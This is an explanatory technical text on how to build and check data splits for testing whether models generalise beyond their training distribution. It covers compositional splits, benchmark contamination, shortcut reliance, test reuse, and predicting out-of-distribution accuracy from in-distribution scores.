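This rule can distinguish splits that have the same divergence. Each verb and object pair can be written as a program, such as wash(car). In the diagonal split, wash(car) never occurs in training but paint(car) does. "Wash" and "paint" both stand at the start of a program, which counts as a similarity of 1. In training, the two verbs take four objects between them and share two, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The average of the two similarities is 0.75.

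Now suppose training pairs "wash" and "paint" only with "table" and "boat", and "lift" and "sell" only with "car" and "door". The test contains the other eight pairs. Atom divergence is still 0 and pair divergence is still 1. But the closest match for wash(car) is now lift(car), and "wash" and "lift" share no objects in training. The average therefore falls to 0.5, so the rule predicts a harder split.

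The number of partners each part has in training also matters. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, inserted 100 artificial facts into ten sentence templates, varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, and tested small transformers on the remaining combinations. No combination appeared in both training and test, so the pair divergence was 1 at every setting. With one or two templates per fact, the models learned the training combinations perfectly but could fail on new ones, in ways that depended on how the templates differed. With many templates per fact, they also succeeded on new combinations but took longer to train.

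Bogin and colleagues used their rule to build deliberately hard splits. They pick a local structure, collect all the structures similar to it, and hold out every program that contains any of them. The test may take up no more than 30% of the program templates, and every symbol in it must also occur in training. They did this for COVR, a set of artificial questions about objects in pictures, and Overnight, a set of database questions from several domains. The average accuracies were:

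| What the developer holds out | COVR | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen templates | 94.6% | 54.2% |
| A family of similar two-symbol structures | 32.8% | 23.1% |
| The same, counting only parents and children | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| A random half of such a parent and child family | 92.6% | 38.6% |

The last row supports the idea that similarity matters, since accuracy on COVR was almost as high as on unseen templates when half the family stayed in training. However, the results behind these averages vary widely. The 19.7% average, for example, has a standard deviation of 34.6 points. Bogin and colleagues also discarded splits that their rule rated as too easy, so these figures describe selected hard cases.

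The rule also predicted accuracy on splits made in other ways. Over 124 splits of COVR, the correlation between predicted easiness and actual accuracy was 0.79 for two-symbol structures, against 0.36 for compound divergence. Over 50 splits of Overnight, it was 0.84 against 0.60. Squaring the correlations shows that compound divergence explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy on COVR and 36% on Overnight, much less than on CFQ. One likely reason is that Keysers and colleagues built most of their splits to cover the full range of divergences, and a measure can predict accuracy less well on splits that weren't made with it.

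### Splits on a model's own features

A person has to define the parts before using either of these methods. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, let a trained model group the examples instead. They worked with two collections of about 20,000 social media posts each, one from Reddit and one (HateXplain) from Twitter and Gab, in which people had labelled the hateful posts. Their procedure has four steps:

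1. Train a reference model to detect hate speech on the dataset.
2. For each post, take the list of numbers that represents it inside the model just before the model gives its answer. Posts that the model treats alike have similar numbers.
3. Group the posts into between 3 and 50 clusters by these numbers.
4. Put whole clusters into the test until it holds about 10% of the data, with the same proportion of hateful posts as the training part. Top it up with single posts if necessary.

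Closest-Split, the harder of two versions, starts the test set with the cluster farthest from all the others and then adds its nearest neighbours, so the training data lack one connected region of posts. Züfle and colleagues trained new models on the remaining posts.

The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. On random splits of the Reddit data, four models scored about 82. On Closest-Split they mostly scored between 0 and 25. On HateXplain, which has three classes, scores fell by about 36 points to the level of guessing or below. Splits made with one model were also hard for the other three, so a developer comparing several models needs to run the procedure only once.

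The posts left for training were an adequate sample to learn from. Züfle and colleagues had set aside some ordinary posts at the start, and the new models did about as well on these as models trained on random splits. But the held-out posts could still be inherently harder. One HateXplain test set came from the region between the hateful and the harmless posts, where unclear cases are likely to be common. To find out whether those posts are harder, a tester would have to train another model partly on posts from that region, the same kind of comparison that Koh and colleagues made for WILDS.

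The procedure can expose a weakness that nobody thought to look for, but the developer may be unable to identify it. Züfle and colleagues compared the drops in score with properties such as post length, rare words and the groups the posts attacked. Low word overlap between training and test went with larger drops on HateXplain but not on Reddit, and no single property accounted for the drops on both datasets. It is therefore hard to predict from a failure on such a split which users or posts the model will handle badly. Züfle and colleagues think their splits probably underestimate performance in real use and recommend them for research only.

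### Controlling how much is new

The verb and object example has two factors, so a new combination is a new pair. With more factors, some combinations are newer than others. If the training data contains no small blue cubes, it may still contain small cubes and blue cubes, or it may contain no example that combines any two of these properties.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) control this with a number they call c. For each factor, such as shape, size or colour, the developer marks some values as reserved. Images with at most c reserved values go into training, and the rest go into the test. The procedure is called orthotopic because it is equivalent to cutting orthotopes, which are boxes with any number of dimensions, out of the space of possible combinations.

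With three factors, the settings work like this:

- **c = 0.** No reserved value ever occurs in training. The test requires the model to recognise values it has never seen.
- **c = 1.** Each reserved value occurs in training, but never together with another one. If "small", "blue" and "cube" are all reserved, the model sees small red balls but no small cubes.
- **c = 2.** Any two reserved values can occur together in training, but not all three. The model sees small cubes and blue cubes, but no small blue cubes.
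- **c = 3.** Nothing is held out.

Camposampiero and colleagues chose the reserved values so that roughly 60% of the images stayed in training whatever the value of c. They trained more than 5,000 image models in all. One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of simple shapes with four labelled factors: shape, size, and horizontal and vertical position. An answer counted as correct only if the model got all four right:

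| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 21.4% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0% | 35.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Swin-Base | 0% | 37.7% | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| A separate network for each factor | 0% | 61.3% | 99.6% | 97.2% |

All four models scored almost 100% on new images of familiar combinations. The zeros in the first column are unsurprising, because a classifier can't learn a label that never occurs in its training data. The jump between c = 1 and c = 2 is more informative, because two studies could both test the same model on "unseen combinations" of these shapes and report 21% and 87%.

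Difficulty doesn't always fall as c rises. Swin-Base did much worse at c = 3 than at c = 2. The columns also differ in their reserved values, which change with c to keep the training part the same size.

Before the orthotopic procedure, researchers often ran strict tests of combinations by holding out values of two factors at a time and training a new model for each pair of factors, so six factors required 15 training runs. The orthotopic procedure tests all the factors in one run for each value of c. Scores were 11.6% lower on average than with separate pairs, which Camposampiero and colleagues attribute partly to the larger share of data they held out.

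Unlike the MCD method, this procedure does not keep the atoms balanced. Suppose the developer reserves "lift", "sell", "table" and "boat" in the verb and object example and sets c to 1. The test then consists of the four pairs in one corner of the grid. "Lift" makes up one-sixth of the verbs in training but half of those in the test, and the other three reserved words are similarly overrepresented in the test. The atom divergence is 0.42, far above the limit of 0.02 for CFQ. Some of the drop on such a test could occur because the reserved values are rare in training.

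### Requirements, costs, and harder kinds of data

| Method | What the developer needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compound divergence | A grammar that records the parts of each example, or answers in a formal language | A search through the dataset, and data that go unused |
| Local structures | Answers in a formal language | Many splits with a training run for each, because results vary so much |
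| Latent features | Labelled examples and a reference model | One extra training run and the clustering, and a result that is hard to interpret |
| Orthotopic procedure | A label for every factor that matters | Roughly 40% of the data, and one training run for each value of c |

Free text meets few of these requirements. Keysers and colleagues considered an existing set of questions that people had reworded, but decided that the parts of the questions would be hard to label consistently. Treating words as atoms and word pairs as compounds is a poor substitute, because "bank" would be the same atom in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Most word pairs are also rare, so even a random split would put many of them on only one side and appear to have a high compound divergence.

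Analysing only the formal answer misses difficulties in the question's wording. The Overnight dataset has two versions with the same programs, one with computer-generated questions and one in which people rephrased them. Rephrasing cut the models' accuracy from about 60% to about 27% and made the local-structure rule less reliable. With three-symbol structures, the chance that the rule rated a correctly answered question as easier than an incorrectly answered one fell from 91% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The latent-feature method works on free text, but the developer won't know exactly what the split holds out.

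Agent tasks, in which a model works towards a goal by using software tools, are harder still. A developer can label each task with a goal, a tool and a type of website, and hold out combinations with the orthotopic procedure. For example, training might include refunds handled by email and appointments made through a calendar, while the test uses refunds that involve the calendar. But the agent chooses its own steps, so it may complete the refund without opening the calendar, in which case its success is not evidence that it can handle the held-out combination. The developer has to read the record of each run to see which combinations occurred. Compound divergence has the same problem, because the compounds depend on the actions the agent takes and do not exist until it has done the task.

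All four methods also require known training data. For a general-purpose language model, a tester can usually calculate the test's divergence only from any fine-tuning data (examples used for additional training on a particular task), not from the original training text.

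## Checking that the split tests what it claims to test

A developer can build a split carefully and still end up testing something else. The examples may carry marks of the dataset they came from, or the model may have met the held-out structure before the developer's own training began. Five checks can expose such faults:

| Possible fault | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| 1. The examples reveal their source | A simple classifier can name the source, and scores drop when a whole source is left out |
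| 2. Earlier training included the held-out structure | A search of the training data finds it or, if the data are secret, small changes to familiar questions lower the score |
| 3. The test part is harder or longer | Methods that the shift should not affect also do worse on it |
| 4. The same shortcut works on both sides | Within the test, accuracy is much lower where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
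| 5. Developers have used the test too often | Scores drop on a fresh test made in the same way |

A harder test part makes a model look worse than it is. The other four faults make it look better.

### Does the source give away the answer?

Companies that run language models often use a classifier to flag malicious prompts before the model acts on them. Researchers usually train these classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and test them on other examples from the same datasets, and the classifiers score almost perfectly. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well they do on a dataset left out of training.

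Fomin combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In the main experiment, the language model Llama-3.1-8B processes each prompt, and a classifier uses the model's activations (its internal numbers) at the end of the prompt. The classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

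Fomin first used cross-validation, which divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996, but it fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The share of pairs that the classifier put in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 and was widest for the smallest model.

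Part of the gap may come from how the lower figure was calculated. It pools scores from 17 classifiers, one for each held-out dataset (Fomin merged two closely related ones), and these scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. For ordinary emails from the company Enron, a classifier trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, while one trained without any flagged 17%. On the six datasets where Fomin could make this comparison, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

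A likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using a more interpretable version of them. Always naming the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

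A developer can easily run this dataset-identity classifier on any mixture of sources. It shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it. The drop under leave-one-dataset-out testing is better evidence that it does, although a dataset can also be hard because it contains a kind of prompt that no other dataset has. The one-sided datasets don't fully explain the drop, because on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when Fomin held out the whole dataset.

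### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin also looked for the features responsible. Single activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin converted them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The classifier gives feature j a weight w_j when it trains on all the datasets, and a weight w_j(−i) when it trains without dataset i. The feature's coefficient retention is the smallest ratio between the two:

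r_j = min over i of [w_j(−i) / w_j]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.2 without C. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.1, so its retention is 0.1, and nearly all its apparent value depended on dataset C. A negative retention means removing a dataset turns the feature from a sign of malice into a sign of innocence.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 were for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the gap. Retention is useful for finding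 suspicious features to inspect, but it doesn't measure how much of a score comes from shortcuts.

Seven standard fixes failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, deleting the shortcut features, and training the classifier so that an adversarial network could not distinguish the datasets. The fixes changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify malicious prompts.

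This overlap is unsurprising. If every example of one kind of attack comes from one dataset, an algorithm can't learn from the training data which features belong to the attack and which to the dataset. Learning the difference would require examples of that kind of attack from several sources.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too easy if the held-out dataset closely resembles one in training. When Fomin held out two similar datasets of harmful requests together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Developers should check for similar datasets and duplicate prompts before deciding what counts as one source. Because these datasets are fixed, even a classifier whose accuracy doesn't drop on held-out datasets might fail against attackers who adapt to it.

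### Has the model met the structure before?

Leaving a dataset out of the classifier's training doesn't remove it from the training of the language model the classifier is built on. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. Researchers had long tested image models on drawings and paintings, which were new to models trained on photographs. CLIP did so well on these tests that many people thought it had learned to handle unseen styles.

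Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked how common the styles were in training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They ran the classifiers on 200 million images of the kind used to train CLIP. At least 7.9% of these, about 16 million, were renditions.

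They next trained new CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained. Average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style was:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
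| A random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

All three models did about equally well on photographs, so the photograph-only model was not worse in general. More than half of the usual accuracy on renditions depended on training on renditions. That share hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so the problem is less likely to disappear with more data.

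Searching for copies of the test images would have missed the renditions in the training data. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had removed near-duplicates of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Several of the test sets also contained images of the wrong style. The photograph-only model scored 22.0% on "renditions" with the original test sets and 17.8% with the corrected ones.

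Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tested CLIP on 33 datasets after additional training on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. CLIP did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet (correlation −0.76). Instead of training a new model without a collection of images in several styles, they also tried to make CLIP forget the collection, which takes less compute. Accuracy on the collection's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a version that had similar extra training without the forgetting. But average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%. Because forgetting damaged other abilities too, a model that has forgotten sketches is only a rough stand-in for one that never saw any.

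### What "held out" means when the training data are secret

Because commercial developers often keep their training sources secret, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an outside tester usually knows only what the prompt and any fine-tuning data leave out. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a model can get an unfair advantage, each of which needs its own remedy:

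| The model has had access to | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The test question, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the test private |
| The document that the question came from | Control the sources, or ask questions that combine several |
| The outcome that the question asks about | Ask about events after the end of training |
| Many questions with the same pattern | Change the details, or generate new questions |
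| The answer, which it found during the test | Isolate the model and read the record of each run |

Keeping a test private deals only with the first row. For instance, if a private medical test is written from published case reports, a model may still score well by recalling those reports.

A model can also be partly familiar with a dataset it was not trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a detector that scores datasets at nearly 100% if they were in a model's training data. Some datasets that were not in the training data still scored as high as 60%, because it included closely related text. The usual check, which searches for shared sequences of words, cannot find such relationships.

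Anyone who claims that something is held out should therefore state what it is held out from. A tester can support the claim that it was "absent from our fine-tuning data" or "written after the model's release", but usually not that it is "new to the model". Angulo and colleagues propose a form for reporting scores on which "unknown" is a valid answer to questions about contamination.

### Three remedies

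Controlled pretraining, as in the CLIP experiment, gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers know everything the model trained on. But it requires training a new model for every question, and outsiders can't afford to train the largest language models this way. They have to assume that a result from a smaller model also holds for the largest ones.

Synthetic tasks are cheaper. *FictionalQA* (2025) is a dataset of invented facts, which no model can have learned from elsewhere. An invented programming library or grammar serves the same purpose. But the pattern of a task may be familiar even when its content is new, so a model might solve an invented word problem by following thousands of similar ones.

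Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a model relied on a familiar pattern. Before scoring anything, the tester chooses changes that leave the task intact, such as different names, different numbers or an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer. The tester then reports scores on the original and altered questions. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the model probably did rely on the pattern, though the difference is not proof.

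The third remedy is to test on data from after training ended. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did this to compare 13 forecasting methods on seven groups of time series, including electricity data, exchange rates and visits to Wikipedia pages. Every value to be forecast dated from 2026, after the release of the newest model. Six of the methods were models pretrained on large collections of other series, and a pretrained model did best on five of the seven groups. The largest lead was on weekly Wikipedia visits, where the best pretrained model had an error 28% below that of the best classical method.

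One family of these models, TimesFM, trained mostly on Wikipedia visits from earlier years. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series. TimesFM models placed an average of 0.53 ranks ahead of a rival family on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 ahead on all other series. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the difference. The effect is modest and comes from one training collection and one matching subject, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association. It still illustrates why a later date is not enough, since the new date rules out memorised answers but Wikipedia visits in 2026 behave much like those of earlier years. To test a model on a new domain, developers have to hold out that domain, and outsiders can do the same only if they know what the model trained on.

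### Is the test part harder or longer?

Length is the easiest source of difficulty to check. If the held-out part has a larger share of long questions than the ID part, that alone can lower the score. The developer can remove this effect by comparing scores on questions of similar length.

The comparison is impossible if the ID part has no long questions. The developer then needs the more resource-intensive check from WILDS, which involves training a second model partly on examples of the held-out kind.

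When difficulty has no obvious measure, testers can estimate it from how well a simple method does. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report errors relative to those of a naive forecast on earlier data. The newest TimesFM model had an error of 0.69 on daily Wikipedia visits and 2.42 on exchange rates. These two numbers alone don't show whether the higher error comes from the model or the data. But repeating the exchange rate from a few days earlier gave an error of 2.41, and no two of the 13 methods differed significantly, which suggests that exchange rates are very hard to predict.

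### Does the same shortcut work on both sides?

A model can still do well on a test from a new source by using a shortcut it learned in training. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied this in models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a given passage. All the models had trained on SQuAD, a popular dataset of such questions. Earlier research had documented several of their shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near words that the passage shares with the question.

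To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues divide SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it does not. They then compute the relative drop in the model's accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that scores 90% on the first group and 72% on the second has a drop of 20%.

They ranked the models by average reliance on five shortcuts, and again by score on each of five OOD datasets. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ranking from the ordinary ID test on SQuAD had a τ of 0.70 with the shortcut ranking, so the two put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order. Three OOD datasets did somewhat better, with values of at least 0.75. The other two did far worse, with 0.25 for SearchQA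 and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, which is close to no relation.

The ID test had an advantage because it used the same questions as the measurement of reliance. Even so, two datasets that researchers had used to test generalisation were almost no help in identifying which models avoided these shortcuts. Although NewsQA had a high τ of 0.75, choosing the model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model available.

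Štefánik and colleagues then trained a model on each OOD dataset and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. The shortcuts therefore work in those datasets too, and a model that uses them may gain points on the OOD test. But TriviaQA was the best of the five at ranking models by reliance, so a dataset from which models learn shortcuts can still be a good test of shortcut reliance. Štefánik and colleagues could not fully explain why some datasets were better tests than others. They suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions makes those tests measure how well a model copes with the format.

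A developer can apply the same method to a new test by marking the questions where a known shortcut fails and reporting accuracy on those separately. This works only for shortcuts someone has already identified.

### How often have developers used the test?

Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model that would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 83%, and the team will report a chance difference as an improvement.

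In practice, the damage is often smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test. One explanation, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also discusses, is that models built for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. Their scores rise and fall together, so luck inflates the best score less.

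Newer benchmarks may be more vulnerable because they report many scores for each model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, over part of the range it studies, the penalty for reusing a test grows exponentially with the number of criteria. It also describes deliberate attempts to exploit four language-model benchmarks and concludes that the evidence for safe reuse should be re-examined.

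Even when models are similar to one another, researchers who spend years improving scores on a structural split with one held-out verb will tend to keep methods that suit that verb. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this gradual selection to repeated use of a validation set. The best protection is to make several splits by the same procedure, each with a different structure held out, and to leave at least one unused until the end. If a method does much better on the old split than on the unused one, and the two are equally hard, the old score was partly due to reuse.

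The safeguards Dhar and colleagues list include separate tuning data and the Ladder algorithm, which publishes a new leaderboard score only when it clearly beats the previous best. This limits how much people can learn from small changes in their scores.

### Testing the rules as well as the answers

Even a split that passes all five checks shows only whether a model's answers are right. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) object that right answers do not show which rules, if any, the model has found. They also argue that, because of pretraining, "unseen" combinations can no longer be relied on to be unseen. They instead drop the split, show the model every example, and ask it to write a program that produces the outputs from the inputs.

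In their task, the input is a string of four letters and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each position in the string has two possible letters and controls four cells, so there are 16 possible strings. A good program needs only eight short rules, one for each letter in each position. Each rule links one letter to four cells and has a size of 5, for a total of 40. A program that merely lists all 16 cases links four letters to 16 cells each time, for a total of 320. Every wrong output adds 20 to the size, as if the program had to list that case separately. If L is the resulting total, kept between 40 and 320, the score is:

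C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280

A correct program of size 40 scores 100, and a mere list scores 0. A program of size 60 with three errors has an L of 120 and scores about 71.

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid and 0.7 when each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, although the examples contained just as much information about the rules. Its programs for the random grids were almost always correct, but they did little more than list the cases. Scoring only the outputs would have missed this. GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote short programs that got nearly every case wrong.

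Xu and colleagues also ran a conventional test, in which models saw eight of the 16 examples and had to fill in grids for new strings. Qwen-Max got all of these right for the row version, but its programs averaged only 46.7. The two measures were not significantly correlated across models. This is hard to interpret, because models may have filled in grids correctly without finding the rules, or they may use rules that they cannot write down as a program. Xu and colleagues accept that nobody has shown a link between the program a model writes and the process by which it answers.

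A short, correct program is good evidence that a model has found the rules, because anyone can read it and run it on new inputs. A poor program is weaker evidence that the model hasn't found them. The method also needs a task with exact rules and a reliable way to measure a program's size, which rules out most free text and most work with software tools.

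## Do better in-distribution scores predict better scores after a shift?

A structural split takes work to build and check, and labelled examples from the place where a model will run may not exist yet. Developers could skip much of that work if the model with the best in-distribution (ID) score were always also the best after a shift. This is very nearly true on many image datasets. On others the relation is weak, and sometimes models with higher ID scores do worse after the shift.

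### Accuracy on the line

Statistical theory gives little reason to expect a consistent relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Its standard guarantee is that a model's ID and OOD accuracy differ by at most d, a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 60% to 100% OOD, and almost any other good model would have a similar range.

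In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods (which copy the labels of the most similar training examples) to modern neural networks. They tested each model on in-distribution and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. After they applied a probit transformation to both accuracies, the points fell close to a straight line for many of the shifts.

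The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line in ordinary percentages would sooner or later run off the chart. The finding, known as accuracy on the line, is that one slope a and one intercept b fit nearly all the models:

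Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from a different source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
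| Satellite images up to 2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (models pretrained on ImageNet) | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

Suppose the line for some shift has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28, so its transformed OOD accuracy is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.53, which converts back to 70%. The same calculation for other models gives:

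| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 91% |

Every model loses some accuracy under the shift, but improving in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 95% raises out-of-distribution accuracy by about nine points. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer, or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line relating the two accuracies but not above it.

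How useful the line is to a developer depends on the scatter around it. If the transformed OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical deviation from the line of 0.05, or about 1.4 percentage points for a model at 80%. An R² of 0.75 leaves about 7 points. Even a very tight fit can't determine which of two models will score higher OOD when their ID scores are half a point apart.

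The line also provides a baseline for robustness. A model with 90% ID and 76% OOD accuracy is six points above the 70% that the line predicts, and researchers call this difference its effective robustness. A model with 95% ID and 79% OOD accuracy is on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. The second model is still the better choice to deploy, because it will make fewer mistakes. Effective robustness helps show whether a training method helps with the shift itself or just produces a better model.

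*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on gradually increasing changes to images. Larger models in one family lost less accuracy under these changes. But after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between model size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.36, so the larger models' advantage came from better in-distribution accuracy rather than from size itself.

The same correction helps compare two OOD tests. If both tests have a correlation of 0.9 with ID accuracy, they will correlate at about 0.81 with each other even if they share nothing else. The partial correlation, which removes the part due to ID accuracy, is then (0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) recommends partial correlation for deciding whether success on one shifted language test tells us about success on another.

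Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy after the shift, such as adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 images. In the WILDS tumour-detection dataset, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the unseen hospital. That is about as bad as the theoretical guarantee allows, and this is one of the medical datasets where a wrong forecast would matter most.

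### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

To fit the line, a developer needs labelled OOD examples, and anyone who has those can measure OOD accuracy directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They looked at how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy lies on a line, agreement between pairs of networks usually lies on a line too, with almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore proceed as follows:

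1. Train at least three networks on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled ID examples.
2. For every pair of networks, calculate the share of ID inputs on which they agree, and then the share of unlabelled OOD inputs on which they agree.
3. Apply the probit transformation to these shares and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the points are scattered, stop, because accuracy probably doesn't lie on a line either.
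5. Otherwise, use the slope and intercept to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 92% of ID inputs and 73.4% of OOD inputs, and another pair on 85% and 62.9%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the estimate is again 70%, and nobody has labelled a single OOD example. (Two points always fit a line perfectly, so a real check needs more pairs.)

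On the satellite images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and the agreement line 0.954. On the tumour images, neither accuracy nor agreement fitted a line (R² values of 0.26 and 0.23), so the developer would have seen the problem at step 4. Where agreement did lie on a line, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by 2% or less on average. The slopes differed more on CIFAR-10.2, at 0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement, a statistically significant difference. The match between the lines also holds only for neural networks. For other kinds of model, agreement may lie on a different line from accuracy.

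The method depends on networks making different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes on OOD inputs, they will agree even when they are wrong, and the estimate will be too high. This is a particular problem for foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to a task with a little further training), because several adapted copies of one foundation model start out almost identical.

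Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried three ways of making the copies differ. They shuffled the order of the training examples, gave each copy a different random 10% of the data, or started each copy with a different random final layer (the part that turns the model's internal numbers into an answer). Only the random final layers reliably produced matching lines. On four shifts in images and text, this method's average error was between 3.5% and 14.6% of the true score. With shuffled data, the error was between 9.6% and 37%, because the copies agreed too much on OOD inputs. On language tasks, a developer can also combine adapted versions of several foundation models. This is less safe with images, because models pretrained on different image collections can have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy.

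Independent comparisons are less encouraging. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods of predicting performance without labels, including agreement, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods predicted performance well on artificial corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. *ALSA* (2025) describes a newer method whose error stayed below 10% on every dataset tested, while the older methods exceeded 10% on at least one.

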